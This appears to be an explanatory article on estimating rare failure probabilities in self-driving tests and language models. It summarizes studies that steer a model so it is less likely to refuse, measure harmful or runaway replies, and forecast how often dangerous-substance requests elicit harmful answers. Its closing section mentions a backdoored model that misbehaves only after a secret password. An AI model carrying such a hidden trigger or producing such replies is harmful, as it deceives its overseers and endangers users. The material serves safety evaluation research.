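Concentrating on dangerous moments also keeps the weights from varying too much. A drive's weight is the product of the ratios P/Q at each of its moments. If the altered traffic raised the average squared ratio to just 1.01 at each of 1,000 independent moments, the average squared weight of a whole drive would be 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and the estimate would be nearly useless. If the other drivers behave normally except at a few critical moments, the ratio is exactly 1 at every remaining moment and doesn't affect the weight.

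The estimate is unbiased only with respect to the model of normal traffic. Waymo's recent problems involved construction zones and police officers directing traffic by hand. If a simulator contains no police officers, reweighting can't show how the car responds to them, however much the method accelerates testing.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the Norwegian certification company DNV, describes a method from 2026. The tester first fits a statistical model that predicts which starting conditions lead to failure, and uses it to choose tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. In the main campaign, the tester mixes these targeted tests with ordinary ones, reweights the results and calculates an upper confidence bound.

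One trial tested adaptive cruise control, which has to brake a car safely behind another. Engineers had used a simplified model to calculate which starting conditions were safe, but a more realistic simulation showed failures in a small region near the edge of that set. The weighted estimates converged faster than those from plain sampling, and a drone trial also gave tighter bounds. DNV says the bounds hold only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed operating conditions are right.

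### One prompt and many replies

In language models, a rare failure can come from the random choice of words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often it leads to a harmful reply. They first gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of them when it always chose the most probable next token. When it chose tokens at random and replied 10,000 times to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

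Angell and colleagues measure such probabilities with fewer samples by building an unsafe version of the model. They use *activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, to make it less likely to refuse. They then sample replies from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. According to the abstract, 500 samples are enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000. With plain sampling, there would be about a 5 percent chance that 500 replies included even one harmful one.

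They also mix the original model's probabilities into the unsafe model's at each token. This limits the weights less than keeping half of all tests ordinary does. With equal mixing, the ratio for each token is at most 2, but a 100-token reply can have a weight of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Another of their options is to let the original model take over after the first few tokens. If it takes over after ten, the weight can't exceed 2^10, or about 1,000.

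The comparison with plain sampling used 10,000 replies per prompt and excluded prompts that produced no harmful replies in that sample. It therefore can't confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000, although Angell and colleagues report some as low as 5 × 10^-12. That estimate was for Phi-4's replies to a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and a simple rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues conclude that an estimate for a single prompt is a poor guide to behaviour in deployment. Their method also needs access to the model's weights, and mistakes by the model that judges the replies affect its estimates.

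### Reaching a rare failure in steps

*Subset simulation*, which Au and Beck published in 2001, replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It requires a severity score for every input, such as how close a car came to a collision. The tester defines sets of increasingly severe inputs, F₁, F₂ and so on, each inside the one before, with the failure region F inside them all. Then

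p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F₅),

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the share of F₁ that also lies in F₂. If each factor is one in ten, the six factors multiply to one in a million.

The tester starts with, say, 1,000 random inputs and keeps the 100 most severe. The lowest severity among these becomes the first threshold. A program then makes small random changes to the retained inputs and rejects any result that falls below the threshold. It accepts or rejects the other changes so that inputs above the threshold keep the relative frequencies they have in use. Once 900 new tests bring the set back to 1,000, the tester again keeps the 100 most severe and repeats the process. Reaching a failure rate of one in a million takes 1,000 + 5 × 900, or 5,500 tests.

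With 1,000 independent inputs at each step, each factor has an error of about 9.5 percent, and the product of six factors has an error of about 23 percent. Reducing the product's error to 10 percent would take about 30,000 tests, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The real error is larger because altered inputs resemble the ones they came from, so they are not fully independent.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) applies subset simulation to chatbots in a framework called RareTrap. Small changes to text are hard to define, so RareTrap starts with 200 random numbers and makes small changes to those instead. It converts the numbers into a 40-token prompt using the lists of numbers that a separate *surrogate* model uses to represent tokens. One severity score is the length of the reply, with failure at 20,000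 tokens, and another measures repetition. Both failures waste computing power but do not directly harm anyone.

The tests covered ten models with publicly available weights, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The abstract cites results with "as few as 200 evaluations", but those runs used plain sampling. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused a failure, the program stopped and reported the share that did. This happened in 16 of the 40 evaluations of the open models, and Phi-4-reasoning failed on all 200 prompts each time.

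Runs that needed subset simulation took between 1,900 and 3,700 tests. In one run, Qwen3-14B's repetition score passed thresholds of 0.38, 0.57 and 0.65, and 41 percent of the last set reached the failure level of 0.99. With a 0.1 chance of passing each threshold in turn, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1³ × 0.41, or about one in 2,400. Plain sampling would have produced between one and two failures on average in the same 3,700 tests. The estimated chance of a 20,000-token reply was about one in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its higher reasoning setting and 1.3 percent for GPT-5.4.

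In four configurations, the average of five runs agreed with plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only within the range those comparisons cover, and none of their reported estimates comes near one in a million. They also warn against reading the probabilities as "estimates of deployment prevalence". A formula picks the tokens in their prompts, so the prompts don't resemble what people write. Replacing one surrogate with another changed the estimated repetition rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 5 percent to 0.09 percent. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

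### Rare outputs of small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a simpler problem in which the true probabilities are known. Their models always output the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness is in the input. They draw each input token independently from one of eight artificial distributions, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words, and estimate how often the model outputs a particular token next. The true probabilities lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method can run the model only 65,536 times.

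Two of the methods use importance sampling. They calculate which input tokens would raise the target token's score and draw those more often. Another method can work without finding any input that triggers the target. It records the network's final internal activity on a set of inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. The result is right on average if the two parts are independent, but parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

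The importance sampling methods did best in this study, though the scoring favoured methods that often return zero. Before comparing the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. The adjustment also turned zeros into positive numbers. In Parulekar and Liu's retest without it, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

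Parulekar and Liu's own method applies subset simulation to the network's internal activity. Its estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token. It did better than the recombination method on some measures of error and worse on those that penalise underestimates heavily. Because the sampler can reach internal states that no actual text would produce, Parulekar and Liu offer their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification. All these experiments used models with at most four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot.

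### Extending the tail

A tester can also extrapolate from the riskiest inputs seen so far. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful reply can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. This probability is more informative than a pass. Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of a specific reply directly.

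Let q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggest that for large n

−ln q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten largest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

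For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-8, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and on this model it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in n. The forecast is 10^-4.5 for one query in 10,000, 10^-3.4 for one in 100,000, and 10^-2.5, or about 0.3 percent, for one in a million. If the factor were 0.7 or 0.8, the last forecast would be 0.9 or 0.08 percent, so a small error in fitting ten points can change it roughly threefold.

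Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 1,000 queries in the test set and up to 90,000 in the simulated deployment. Its forecasts of the largest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02 because the probabilities were so small. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, versus 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the data.

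Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions, so they left out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled actual replies and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the largest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

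A deployment can also be dangerous even if no single query is likely to elicit a harmful reply. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting one, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Their forecasts cover at most three orders of magnitude more queries than the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six, twice the largest range they checked, although they suggest that reaching billions would take only slightly more extrapolation. The forecasts also assume that both sets of queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who change their requests in response to the model's answers would break that assumption.

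The studies of language models estimate different probabilities, so their results are not interchangeable:

| Study | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs with independently drawn tokens | The rule for choosing the output, which is a single token |
| Angell and colleagues | The model's random choice of words | The prompt |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts from a surrogate | For the open models, the rule for choosing each token |
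| Jones and colleagues | Queries and the replies to them | The distribution of queries |

### A failing input with no warning signs

Finding rare failures with few tests requires a signal that rises as inputs get closer to failure, and forecasting them requires the tail of the distribution to keep its observed shape beyond the tested range. Suppose a system fails on exactly one of a million equally common inputs, so its failure rate is one in a million. Suppose also that its behaviour on the other inputs doesn't indicate which one fails.

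An importance sampler can make some inputs more likely only by making others less likely. Whatever distribution Q the tester chooses, each test has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the failure, averaged over all the places where it could be. Even a tester who never repeats an input needs about half a million tests on average, which is still on the order of 1/p. The lower bound for hidden failures rests on this argument.

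Subset simulation is no better at finding an isolated failure. If every passing input has the same severity score, the sampler cannot rank them. If the scores differ for reasons unrelated to the failure, the sampler moves towards the wrong inputs. For example, it might collect prompts that get longer and longer replies, while the failing prompt normally gets a short reply and is far from them. The failing prompt belongs to every set in the series by definition, but the sampler reaches it only if a small random change happens to produce it. Worse, the sampler may end at a different, more gradual kind of failure, so that the run looks successful but gives no sign of the isolated one.

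The forecasts of Jones and colleagues can fail in the same way. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave, and all other queries follow the trend in the earlier example. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of not including the phrase. If it doesn't, the forecast for the largest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries is about 0.04 percent. But there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of those queries contains the phrase, which would make the true figure 100 percent.

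Many real failures are not isolated, but how often they are is an empirical question. RareTrap could use reply length as a signal, and steering made harmful replies more common in the models Angell and colleagues tested. For other harms, a judge that gives graded scores might provide a signal by scoring a partly helpful answer to a criminal higher than a refusal. But if a developer has trained a model to misbehave only after a secret password, its replies to prompts without the password may give no hint of this. Comparing an estimate with plain sampling can't show how often very rare failures are isolated, because the comparison works only for failures that plain sampling can still find.

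Knowing how a system works internally can sometimes make it possible to estimate the probability of a rare output without searching for inputs that produce it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But anyone who knows what the model computes can treat its output as random and estimate the probability at about 2^-256. This estimate applies only when inputs are picked at random, since someone who already knows an input that produces the hash can get it every time.
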